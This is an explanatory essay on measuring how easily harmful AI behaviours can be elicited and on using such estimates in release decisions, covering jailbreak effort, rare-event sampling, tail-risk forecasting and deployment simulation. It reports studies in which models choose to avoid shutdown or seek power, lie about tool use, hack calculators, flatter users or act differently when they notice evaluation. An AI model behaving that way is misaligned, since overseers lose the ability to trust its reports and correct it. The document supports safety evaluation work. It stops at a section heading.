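# Using measures of how easily concerning behaviours can be elicited to decide on AI model releases

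## What it means for a behaviour to be easy or hard to elicit

Developers of advanced AI models test them before release for concerning behaviours, which are outputs or actions that could cause serious harm, such as help with a weapon or an AI agent doing something its user didn't authorize. Elicitation means getting a model to show such a behaviour, or an ability. It can involve prompting, repeated attempts, extra tools or further training. Some tests only establish whether a behaviour occurs. Others measure how easily it occurs, which can mean how often it appears in ordinary use, how much time or money an attacker spends before getting it, or how small a change in circumstances is enough to trigger it. These measurements could help a developer decide whether to release, restrict, delay or withdraw a model.

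Suppose two models are equally able to help an untrained person make a chemical weapon. One does so when simply asked. The other refuses, and complies only after a specialist has worked on it for several days. The two would score the same on a test of ability alone. But anyone with an account could misuse the first model, while misusing the second takes skill, patience and motivation, and a developer that monitors its traffic has days to notice the attempt. It is doubtful that the same release decision suits both.

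In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. It described Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as Fable 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Safeguards are the measures that stop people from misusing a model's abilities: refusal training, classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), access limits, and monitoring. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company believed that its new guardrails made Fable 5 safe enough for the public. No capability test could support or refute that belief, because both products use the same underlying model.

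### Capability, propensity and accessibility

Under the usual definition, given in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), a model is capable of something if it would usually succeed when it tried, barring unfavourable conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it successfully on some occasion. A competent model can therefore still perform badly on a test.

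A model's propensities are what it tends to do when nobody pushes it. A model may know how to teach someone to make a bioweapon but not do it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats propensities as systematic tendencies and measures four of them, including risk aversion and giving opinions outside one's knowledge. Between systems of similar capability, differences in these tendencies led to predictable differences in how well they did their tasks. The study only covered mild traits, and dangerous tendencies may not be as regular.

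A behaviour is more accessible when less effort, or a smaller change of circumstances, is enough to elicit it. "Accessibility" is an umbrella term, and no established measure has that name. Researchers use "elicitation difficulty" for how much work someone must do to elicit a behaviour, "robustness" for how much pressure a model's good conduct withstands, and "propensity" when the behaviour appears with no pressure at all, which puts propensity at one end of the scale.

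How easily a behaviour can be elicited does not by itself predict harm. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the assessment of malicious use into plausibility (can the system do it even once?), performance (how well does it do it, and at what cost, compared with other means?) and observed use (do people use it that way?). It points out that it is often unclear what effort or skill is needed to bring out a model's capabilities, and that the likelihood of misuse also depends on the skills, resources and intentions of the people who might try.

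It also matters why a behaviour is hard to elicit. A model may lack the skill until somebody supplies tools and a better working procedure. It may have the skill but refuse to use it. Or it may behave badly only in a rare situation, such as when an agent cannot finish its task within the rules. A lack of skill tends to become less of an obstacle as outsiders build better tools around the model. Refusal can fail suddenly if someone publishes a jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards. A rare situation will arise even without an attacker once enough people use the model for long enough.

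### Units of measurement

Researchers express accessibility in at least six units, and each presupposes a different source of pressure.

| Unit | What it records | Where the pressure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per query | Share of sampled answers that show the behaviour | Ordinary users, who ask and do not push |
| Number of attempts | Tries until the first success, or the chance of success within a fixed number of tries | An adversary who retries |
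| Expert hours | Working time of skilled testers until success | An adversary with skill |
| Money | Expected spending until success | An adversary with a budget |
| Further training | Examples or computing power needed to train the behaviour in, or the refusal out | An adversary who can alter the model; sometimes a customer who means no harm |
| Strength of an internal intervention | Size of the change to the model's weights (its learned parameters) or activations (its internal signals) that brings the behaviour out | The situation itself: the tester's change stands in for circumstances that no test covers |

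A single percentage can hide most of the differences in how hard a behaviour is to elicit. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that the standard attack success rate counts an attack that needed one query the same as one that used its whole budget. The paper's alternative discounts each success by the number of additional steps it took.

Converting one measure of how easily a behaviour can be elicited into another is rarely safe. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, estimated that sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when they have 10 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, then 1 − (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.5, and *p* would be about 7%. But the chance probably varies between attempts, because attackers learn from their failures and some requests are harder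 than others, and the 7% is not an estimate of how often ordinary users would encounter the behaviour.

Money looks like the most general unit because it can cover computing power, queries and labour, but the definition must also specify what the attacker is buying. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines its dollar metric as the expected amount an attacker spends before finding a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that works on at least a set fraction of the harmful requests in a domain. Getting an answer to a single harmful request may cost less.

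A related difficulty, which security engineers met long ago, is that eliciting a behaviour takes less effort after the first success. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026), a guide to threat analysis for vehicle hardware, describes how the certification rules for smart cards rate the effort of finding and demonstrating an attack separately from the effort of repeating it on another device. It also cites the conclusion, from work on machine-learning models for automated driving, that no single value can express an attacker's effort. For the refusing model in the example above, the specialist spent several days discovering a method. If the specialist posts it online and the developer does not close the gap, everyone else can use it with almost no effort.

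### Release options

In a general release, anyone can use the model through an application or a programming interface (API) that lets customers' software send it requests. The weights stay on servers that the developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, block accounts and add safeguards later. Under restricted access, only chosen users get the model or its more dangerous functions. Axios reported that OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners. A developer can also expand access step by step, which is called staged release.

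Delay means holding a model back until further tests or safeguards are in place. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), when the Korean company Naver has identified a risk, its framework calls for either opening the system to authorised users only or withholding it until the company has taken additional measures. Withdrawal means taking a model back out of service, which the developer may choose or a regulator may impose. The European Commission's enforcement actions, including model recalls, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

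The remaining option is to publish the weights for download, which nobody can undo. Hosting platforms can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers that a significant barrier to casual malicious users, but copies survive on private machines and other sites. Publication also removes the developer's ability to gate access, monitor use and roll back a release (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). Anyone with the weights can train away the model's refusals and share the altered copy, and even well-meant training on ordinary data can weaken those refusals. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to set more conservative thresholds for the test results that trigger protective measures in open-weight models. But they add that running and retraining the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise,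 so at the frontier the risk lies mainly with well-resourced actors.

The difference between the two models in the example therefore matters most while the developer keeps the weights. Several days of specialist work is a real obstacle when someone is watching and can respond. Once the weights are published, the model only has to be retrained once, so if refusal training alone makes the behaviour hard to elicit from the refusing model, that model may end up little safer than the compliant one. The distinction between keeping and publishing the weights is not perfectly sharp, because some developers sell customers the ability to train a model further through an API without handing over the weights.

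### Capability thresholds, risk thresholds and safeguards

Developers' safety policies are mostly based on capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes these from risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm that a decision-maker will accept. A risk threshold might require that a model raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by no more than a stated number of percentage points. Aviation has had such limits for decades. In the United States, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

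Risk is what ultimately matters, but estimates of risk from AI are still highly unreliable, and capabilities are easier to test. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, because risk also depends on how many malicious actors there are, how able and willing they are, and how well society has prepared.

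Accessibility is one of these intervening factors. The compliant model and the refusing model cross the same capability threshold but pose different risks. Most safeguards also affect accessibility. Refusal training and classifiers make an ability harder to reach without removing it, although some measures, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data, target the ability itself. A developer can therefore use a capability threshold to decide when safeguards are needed, but to judge whether they are strong enough, it needs some measure of the effort required to defeat them.

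### Why a failed attempt does not prove that a behaviour is out of reach

If testers elicit a behaviour after 40 hours, they have shown that the model can produce it and that eliciting it takes at most 40 hours. If they give up after 40 hours, they have learned only that their own methods were not enough in that time, and someone else may need just one hour.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test of finding and exploiting software flaws in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded with 5% of one class of flaw. Another team then ran the same model inside a new scaffold, a program that organises a model's work and gives it tools. The model then succeeded with 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it had several. A developer that had relied on the 5% result would have underestimated what the model could do.

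The gap also appears outside that test. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, equates the gains from elicitation techniques with those from a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites results from the evaluation organisation METR in which differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions on certain agentic tasks.

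Testers can also miss behaviours by looking in the wrong place. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, warns that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is typically only a lower bound on the worst possible. It gives the example of OpenAI's evaluations in April 2025, which reportedly missed excessive sycophancy in GPT-4o. The model went on to affirm some users' unhealthy behaviour without anyone having to attack it. Some models also recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw so much evaluation awareness in Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

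Failed attempts to elicit a behaviour are some evidence that it is hard to elicit, and the strength of that evidence depends on the evaluators and the tools and access they had. Random sampling supports a statistical limit on how often a behaviour occurs, but only for queries like those in the sample. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart accept that a negative result could in principle be sufficient if evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. Evaluators can gain that advantage by testing versions without safety training or by training the model towards the dangerous task. Goldstein and Sastry argue that a model that still fails under these conditions is unlikely to succeed by default. Evaluators lose the advantage once attackers also have the weights. The advantage also does not address harm from a model acting on its own, because the model might use abilities that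 no human tester elicited.

A workable rule is to match the effort of the test to the effort of the likely attacker. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models asks that elicitation fit both the abilities of potential misusers and the expected use of the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes a motivated bad actor as its standard but concedes that a model's score can always be improved further, so there is no clear point at which to stop. A technique discovered after release may show that the safeguards were insufficient all along. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that developers should publish capability results as lower bounds, along with the test conditions, and should do their elicitation testing before release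 wherever they will have no control afterwards.

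## Estimating rare behaviours from repeated sampling

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can lead to a refusal ninety-nine times and a harmful answer the hundredth time. Evaluators can measure how easily a behaviour is elicited by repeating a query many times and counting how often the behaviour occurs. This works for common behaviours, but rare ones also matter when enough people use the model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour that occurs once in a million messages would occur about 2,500 times a day, yet a test of a few thousand queries would almost certainly miss it.

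### What a clean test leaves open

If testers send a model 3,000 independent queries and see no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000. This is because, at a failure rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^3000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001. For *m* tests with no failures, the limit is about 3/*m*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The true rate could be zero, but it could also be 1 in 1,000, which would mean about 10,000 failures over 10 million queries. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the exact version of this calculation, the Clopper-Pearson interval, to harmful outputs. The two-sided form of the interval gives a slightly looser limit, about 3.7/*m* at the same confidence.

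Developers and researchers publish such zero results. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study of anti-scheming training that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 930. The paper also cites the system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model) for GPT-6 Astra, which gives a share of 0.0% and states that the model made no attempt to get around an automatic review. Such a figure is hard to use without the number of samples.

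The acceptable failure rate depends on the size of the deployment. If a developer will accept at most *K* expected failures in *N* queries, the rate must be below *K*/*N*, and showing this takes about 3*N*/*K* tests without a failure. With a limit of ten failures, a pilot of 10,000 queries needs a rate below 1 in 1,000, which takes 3,000 clean tests to show. A general release with 10 million queries needs a rate below 1 in 1 million, which takes 3 million clean tests, so evidence that justifies a restricted release can be far too weak to justify a general one.

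The risk from deliberate misuse depends mainly on how often one person can retry. At a success rate of 1% per attempt, 69 attempts give an even chance of at least one success, because 0.99^69 is about 0.5, and 230 attempts give a 90% chance. Software can send 230 queries in minutes, so a 1% rate protects against a persistent misuser only if the developer notices the attempts and blocks the account.

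The failure rate also depends on what the evaluator counts as a failure, and this choice can change which model looks worse. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares models on 90 prompts, with 9,000 answers per model. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B produced gibberish in 6.1% of its answers, while Google's Gemma 3N produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.1%.

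### Asking the same question 10,000 times

A model that refuses a question in ordinary testing may still have a small chance of answering it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions, without jailbreaks, to five small open-weight models with safety training. They first generated one answer per question by taking the model's most likely word at each step, then sampled 10,000 answers per question. A separate model judged whether each answer was harmful.

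| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, one answer each | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The models' ranking also changed with the number of samples. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer questions harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but with more than about 1,000 samples per question it answered more of them harmfully. A developer choosing the safer of the two would therefore pick a different model depending on how many samples it took.

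Some of the increase could come from errors by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of the questions would have at least one flagged answer through error alone. The 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge's error rate was lower than that, at least on Olmo's answers. Anyone basing a release decision on such counts would still want people to read the flagged answers.

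### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

Sampling 10,000 answers shows how a model responds to the questions in the test. A deployment contains many more questions, and some will be more likely to elicit concerning behaviour than those in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, most of them at Anthropic) introduces a method for predicting how much more likely they will be to do so.

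Their starting point is the elicitation probability, which is the chance that one sampled answer to a fixed query shows the behaviour. A single answer only tells a tester whether the behaviour occurred that time. The elicitation probability can distinguish a query that works once in a thousand tries from one that works once in a billion, even if both have failed so far. Jones and colleagues use it to forecast three quantities for a deployment of *n* queries:

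- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the *n* queries. It is roughly the strength of the best jailbreak that anyone happens to send.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above some chosen level, such as 50%. It captures queries that bring the behaviour out routinely.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers every query once. If the elicitation probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, it equals 1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ).

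Aggregate risk can be high even when each query is very unlikely to elicit the behaviour. If 10,000 independent queries each have an elicitation probability of 0.01%, the probability that at least one elicits the behaviour is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%.

All three quantities depend heavily on the most dangerous queries, and the test set is too small to contain the most dangerous ones in the deployment. The method therefore extends the trend among the worst test queries:

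1. Convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score ψ = −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. The score rises with *p* and spreads out probabilities that would otherwise all sit next to zero.
2. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For high scores, assume that log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, a straight line with a negative slope *a*.
3. Fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test by least squares.
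4. Let *Q* be the score that only one query in *n* exceeds. Then *S*(*Q*) = 1/*n*, so log(1/*n*) = *aQ* + *b*, which gives *Q* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*. Because *a* is negative, *Q* rises as *n* grows.
5. Convert *Q* back into a probability, *p* = exp(−exp(−*Q*)). This is the forecast of the worst-query risk among *n* queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For a wide range of distributions, the largest of many samples approximately follows one of three distributions. One of these, the Gumbel, gives a straight line in step 2. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel partly by analogy with the scaling laws for training language models. They suggest that later work test which of the three fits best in each case.

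Steps 4 and 5 together imply that −log *p* is proportional to *n*^(1/*a*), so each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log *p* by the same factor. In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−4. −log₁₀ *p* has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of 2/3. Another tenfold increase would lower it to 2.67, a probability of about 0.2%, and the next would lower it to 1.78, a probability of about 1.7%. Someone who repeated the worst query in 100,000 41 times would therefore have roughly an even chance of success, even though no query in the test of 1,000 worked more than once in 10,000 tries.

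The forecast in this example is sensitive to the result for the worst query in the test. If the worst query in 1,000 had been about three times as effective, the same calculation would give 6.4% for the worst in 100,000. If it had been about a third as effective, the forecast would be 0.3%. The real method uses ten points instead of two, which reduces this sensitivity, but the ten worst queries in a test still depend partly on luck.

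### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tried the method on misuse. They picked 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusals to write 100,000 queries about each. Sampling many answers to every query would have taken too much compute, so in most experiments they measured the probability the model assigned to one fixed harmful sentence, or to a key word in it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, they used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, then compared the forecasts with the true values. They also made comparison forecasts from a log-normal curve fitted to all the test queries, which mostly reflects average queries rather than extreme ones.

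When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sizes, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for the log-normal curve. If the 72% and 1.7 figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Increasing the test size from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

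For a release decision, the direction of the error matters more than its average size. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve, whose underestimates also tended to be larger. The gap was wider for forecasts of the frequency of behaviours that no test query had routinely brought out. There the method was off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude and the log-normal curve by 3.3 to 4, so a curve that fits ordinary queries well can still be badly wrong about the worst ones.

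The fixed sentence is a rough proxy, because a model can give the same dangerous information in many different words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted the answers that contained the key word. They looked at cases in which no test query produced the key word more than half the time but some query in the larger set did. The method predicted that the larger set would contain such a query in 75% of these cases, so a developer relying on it would have missed the other quarter.

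The method also worked when nobody was attacking the model. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business uses to set up a model as, for example, a medical or sales assistant. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model picked that option. On individual questions, the method's forecasts of this probability under the worst system prompt were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal curve. The errors rose to 14 and 18 points when no system prompt in the test had made that option the more likely choice, which is when a developer would most want a forecast. When forecasting averages over sets of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

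These results are weaker evidence about how models act as real agents than about how they answer multiple-choice questions. A model that picks the option "resist the shutdown" may not resist when it has tools and a task, and one that doesn't pick it may still resist in that setting. Jones and colleagues give the same caveat.

Their experiments also stop at deployments about a thousand times larger than the test, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would mean running billions of queries. They think the method would extend to that scale with only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. This seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to one day of ChatGPT's traffic covers more than six factors of ten, compared with two for going from 1,000 to 100,000. The further the forecast extends, the more a small error in the slope affects it.

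### Making very rare outputs cheaper to measure

The forecasts need an elicitation probability for each test query, and small probabilities take many samples to estimate. Liu and colleagues estimate that measuring a probability of 1 in 100,000 takes around a million samples, nearly all of them harmless and uninformative.

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed with importance sampling, an old statistical technique. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, and sample from the copy. They weight each harmful answer *x* by *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*), where *P* is its probability under the original model and *Q* its probability under the copy. The average of these weights, with harmless answers counting as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the original model's rate. Suppose, for example, that the copy gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and each of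 them is 2,000 times less likely under the original. The original's rate is then 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. In this case, 500 samples from the copy would contain about 100 harmful answers, while 500 from the original would probably contain none.

In tests, the method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500. It also worked for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and for made-up facts, where the questions were innocent. The comparison is less certain at the lowest probabilities, where 10,000 samples are too few for a precise estimate. For example, ten harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.5 and 1.8 per 1,000.

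The main danger is that the copy rarely produces some kind of harmful answer that the original does produce. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that this makes the estimate unstable. In a typical run the testers would see none of those answers and report a rate that is too low. Yang and colleagues train the copy in a way meant to prevent this. They estimated probabilities down to one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million, their method was on average over 800 times more efficient than plain sampling in the setting where results were easiest to verify. But the models were small (the larger had 2.6 billion parameters), and the events were particular tokens (words or pieces of words) appearing in the output, which are much easier to check for than harm.

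Reichherzer and colleagues take the difference between a model before and after safety training and exaggerate it in reverse until the failure is common. They measure the failure rate there and extrapolate back. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured value. With about 1,000 labelled samples and a scan of unlabelled ones, they could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000 for versions of an 8-billion-parameter model. In one test case, a model sometimes wrote an insecure comparison of two secret codes. Two thousand samples usually contained no failures either before or after the security training, so plain testing could not show whether the training had worked.

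All of these methods need access to the inside of the model. Angell and colleagues' method requires the weights, and Reichherzer and colleagues' method requires both versions of the model and the full probabilities for every next word. A developer has these, but an outside evaluator who can only send queries does not. If a release rule depended on rates of 1 in 100,000, regulators would have to either trust the developer's estimates or get much deeper access than ordinary customers have.

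### Small changes in wording

An accurate estimate for one query may still be a poor guide to how the model behaves. Angell and colleagues used Grok-3 to reword 309 of their harmful questions in 25 ways each. The rewordings kept the meaning and were not designed as attacks, but they could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewording.

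That result is for the worst of 25 versions, so it doesn't show what a typical rewording does. But ordinary sampling confirmed the effect. With 100 answers per question, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of 100 questions in their original wording, and to 61% in their worst rewording. For Phi-4 the figures were 5% and 31%.

The rule of three is less informative when testers repeat the same questions. If they send 30 questions 100 times each and never see the behaviour, they have 3,000 samples, but the limit of 1 in 1,000 applies only to those 30 questions. Testers who want a limit that covers everything a user might ask have to sample the questions as well as the answers.

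Angell and colleagues also tested whether estimates for some wordings predict the risk from others. They randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to a test set and 70% to a simulated deployment. They estimated the chance that at least one of *n* new queries has a risk above τ as 1 − *F*(τ)^*n*, where *F*(τ) is the share of test queries with a risk of at most τ. The predictions were close to the actual results, but this was a fairly easy check because the random split put different wordings of the same questions in both sets. It shows that the method can handle new phrasings of familiar requests, but the risk from new kinds of request may be much harder to predict.

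### What a threshold on these quantities would mean

Yang and colleagues argue that only quantitative estimates let a developer decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. For example, a developer could set a rule that it will release a model only if it forecasts a less than 5% chance that any of 100,000 attempts to get help with a certain weapon would succeed. The average success rate per attempt would then have to be below about 1 in 2 million.

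Such a rule is only meaningful for a stated number of attempts. If people make ten times as many, the chance of at least one success rises from 5% to about 40%, although the model has not changed. The relevant count is attempts at that particular harm, not total traffic, so the developer has to estimate how many people will try. Past traffic may help with this estimate, but a more capable model could attract more people who want to cause that harm.

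A limit on aggregate risk makes sense when one success would be a catastrophe. For less serious behaviours, a limit on the expected number of cases is more useful, because a large deployment will almost certainly produce at least one. Worst-query risk is better when people can share what works. If one query in 100,000 succeeds 20% of the time and the user who wrote it posts it online, the average over all queries soon stops reflecting what users send.

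Whichever quantity the developer chooses, it needs a margin for error. Judging by Jones and colleagues' results, even a good forecast can be off by a factor of ten, which suggests setting the limit on the forecast at no more than a tenth of the risk the developer would accept. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that an underestimate can hide a real failure, while an overestimate causes false alarms and wasted auditing. In their tests on very small models, a method that tended to overestimate did best when they penalised underestimates heavily, and a less biased method usually did best when they penalised both errors equally. For weapons, the method that tends to overestimate seems the right choice.

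Nazeri and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a given query. They search for harmful answers and add up their exact probabilities. The bound holds provided the classifier that labels the answers is right. If it is above the threshold, the developer has a solid reason to hold the model back, but a low bound is no reason to release the model, because the search may have missed most of the harmful answers.

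The forecasts also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues hope that past usage or a small beta test can provide suitable queries, but they acknowledge that people may use a new model in new ways. Evaluation awareness would also break the assumption, even if the queries were perfectly chosen. Measuring how much these problems affect the forecasts requires a comparison with real traffic.

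The forecast assumes that queries come from a fixed process, as they did in the misuse experiments, where the process did not learn from the model's refusals. A real attacker deliberately modifies queries that nearly worked, and so may reach a one-in-a-million query long before sending a million. The forecast is then too low by an unknown amount, and it makes more sense to measure how much time or money the attacker needs. A limit on aggregate risk is therefore best suited to ordinary use and to casual misuse by people who give up after a few attempts.

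Jones and colleagues suggest that developers keep measuring after release so that they depend less on a single forecast. A developer could start with a pilot, estimate elicitation probabilities for the queries that users actually send, and forecast the risk for ten or a hundred times as many. If the forecast stays below the limit, the developer expands access and repeats the measurement. Otherwise, it improves the safeguards first. Each forecast would then extrapolate over a range similar to those in the experiments, rather than from a thousand test queries to billions of real ones.

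## Predicting behaviour rates by simulating a deployment

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, estimated behaviour rates, meaning the share of a model's answers in ordinary use that show a given behaviour. A behaviour rate averages over everything that people send, unlike an elicitation probability, which is for a single query. They replayed real conversations with models that OpenAI had not yet released and counted how often the new answers were bad, then counted again in real use after each release. OpenAI can compare forecasts with real traffic in this way because it keeps records of what people ask ChatGPT.

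### The five steps

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. The researchers add anything new to their list and fix the instructions for the graders, which are models that label answers. The share of answers that a grader flags is the forecast for that behaviour.
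5. After the release, the same graders label a sample of real traffic, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Between steps 4 and 5, the developer decides whether to release the model. The simulation covers only one answer per conversation, so it can't show how the user would have reacted to that answer. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

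The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The graders looked for 20 behaviours. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine concerned misalignment, such as lying about tool use.

Most of the forecasts were retrospective, but those for GPT-5.4 were "outcome-blinded", meaning that the researchers fixed them before seeing the measured rates. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, when the model was public but nobody on the team had looked at the rates. The main results use the second set.

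### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI already tested for disallowed content using real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes these "challenging prompts" as the company's current basis for system cards and launch decisions. Both methods covered 13 cases in which a behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

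Thirteen cases is a small sample. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremism, where they produced no violations from any of the models and so could not predict a change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10.

The forecast rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. Across 60 pairs of behaviour and model, the correlation between forecast and measured rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, some behaviours are a hundred times more common than others in every model, so any method that gets this order roughly right will produce a high correlation. For the 20 behaviours of GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

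Williams and colleagues tested the simulation against that simple assumption. If a grader flags *K* of *N* real answers and the forecast rate is *q*, the forecast's penalty is −[*K* log *q* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *q*)]/*N*, which is small when the forecast made the observed count likely. The simulation had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average penalty was not significantly lower (*p* = 0.66). It did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9. A developer can't use this difference before release because it doesn't yet know which rates will change that much.

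A few behaviours account for most of the difference in penalties. The table gives rates per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
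| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The strongest evidence for the method is its forecast for lying about tools. The rate tripled, and the simulation came within 5% of it, while a forecast of no change would have been far too low. For fabricated facts, however, assuming no change would have been much more accurate than using the simulation. Overall, 12 of the 20 forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous for a release decision than being too high.

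The forecasts registered before release did not significantly beat the previous model's rates (*p* = 0.64) or the challenging prompts (*p* = 0.13). The second set of forecasts did beat the challenging prompts (*p* = 0.006). The researchers then found an error that had made the challenging prompts look worse than they were, and correcting it weakened the result to *p* = 0.047. Because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes, they do not count the result as a confirmed finding.

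### The calculator-hacking miss

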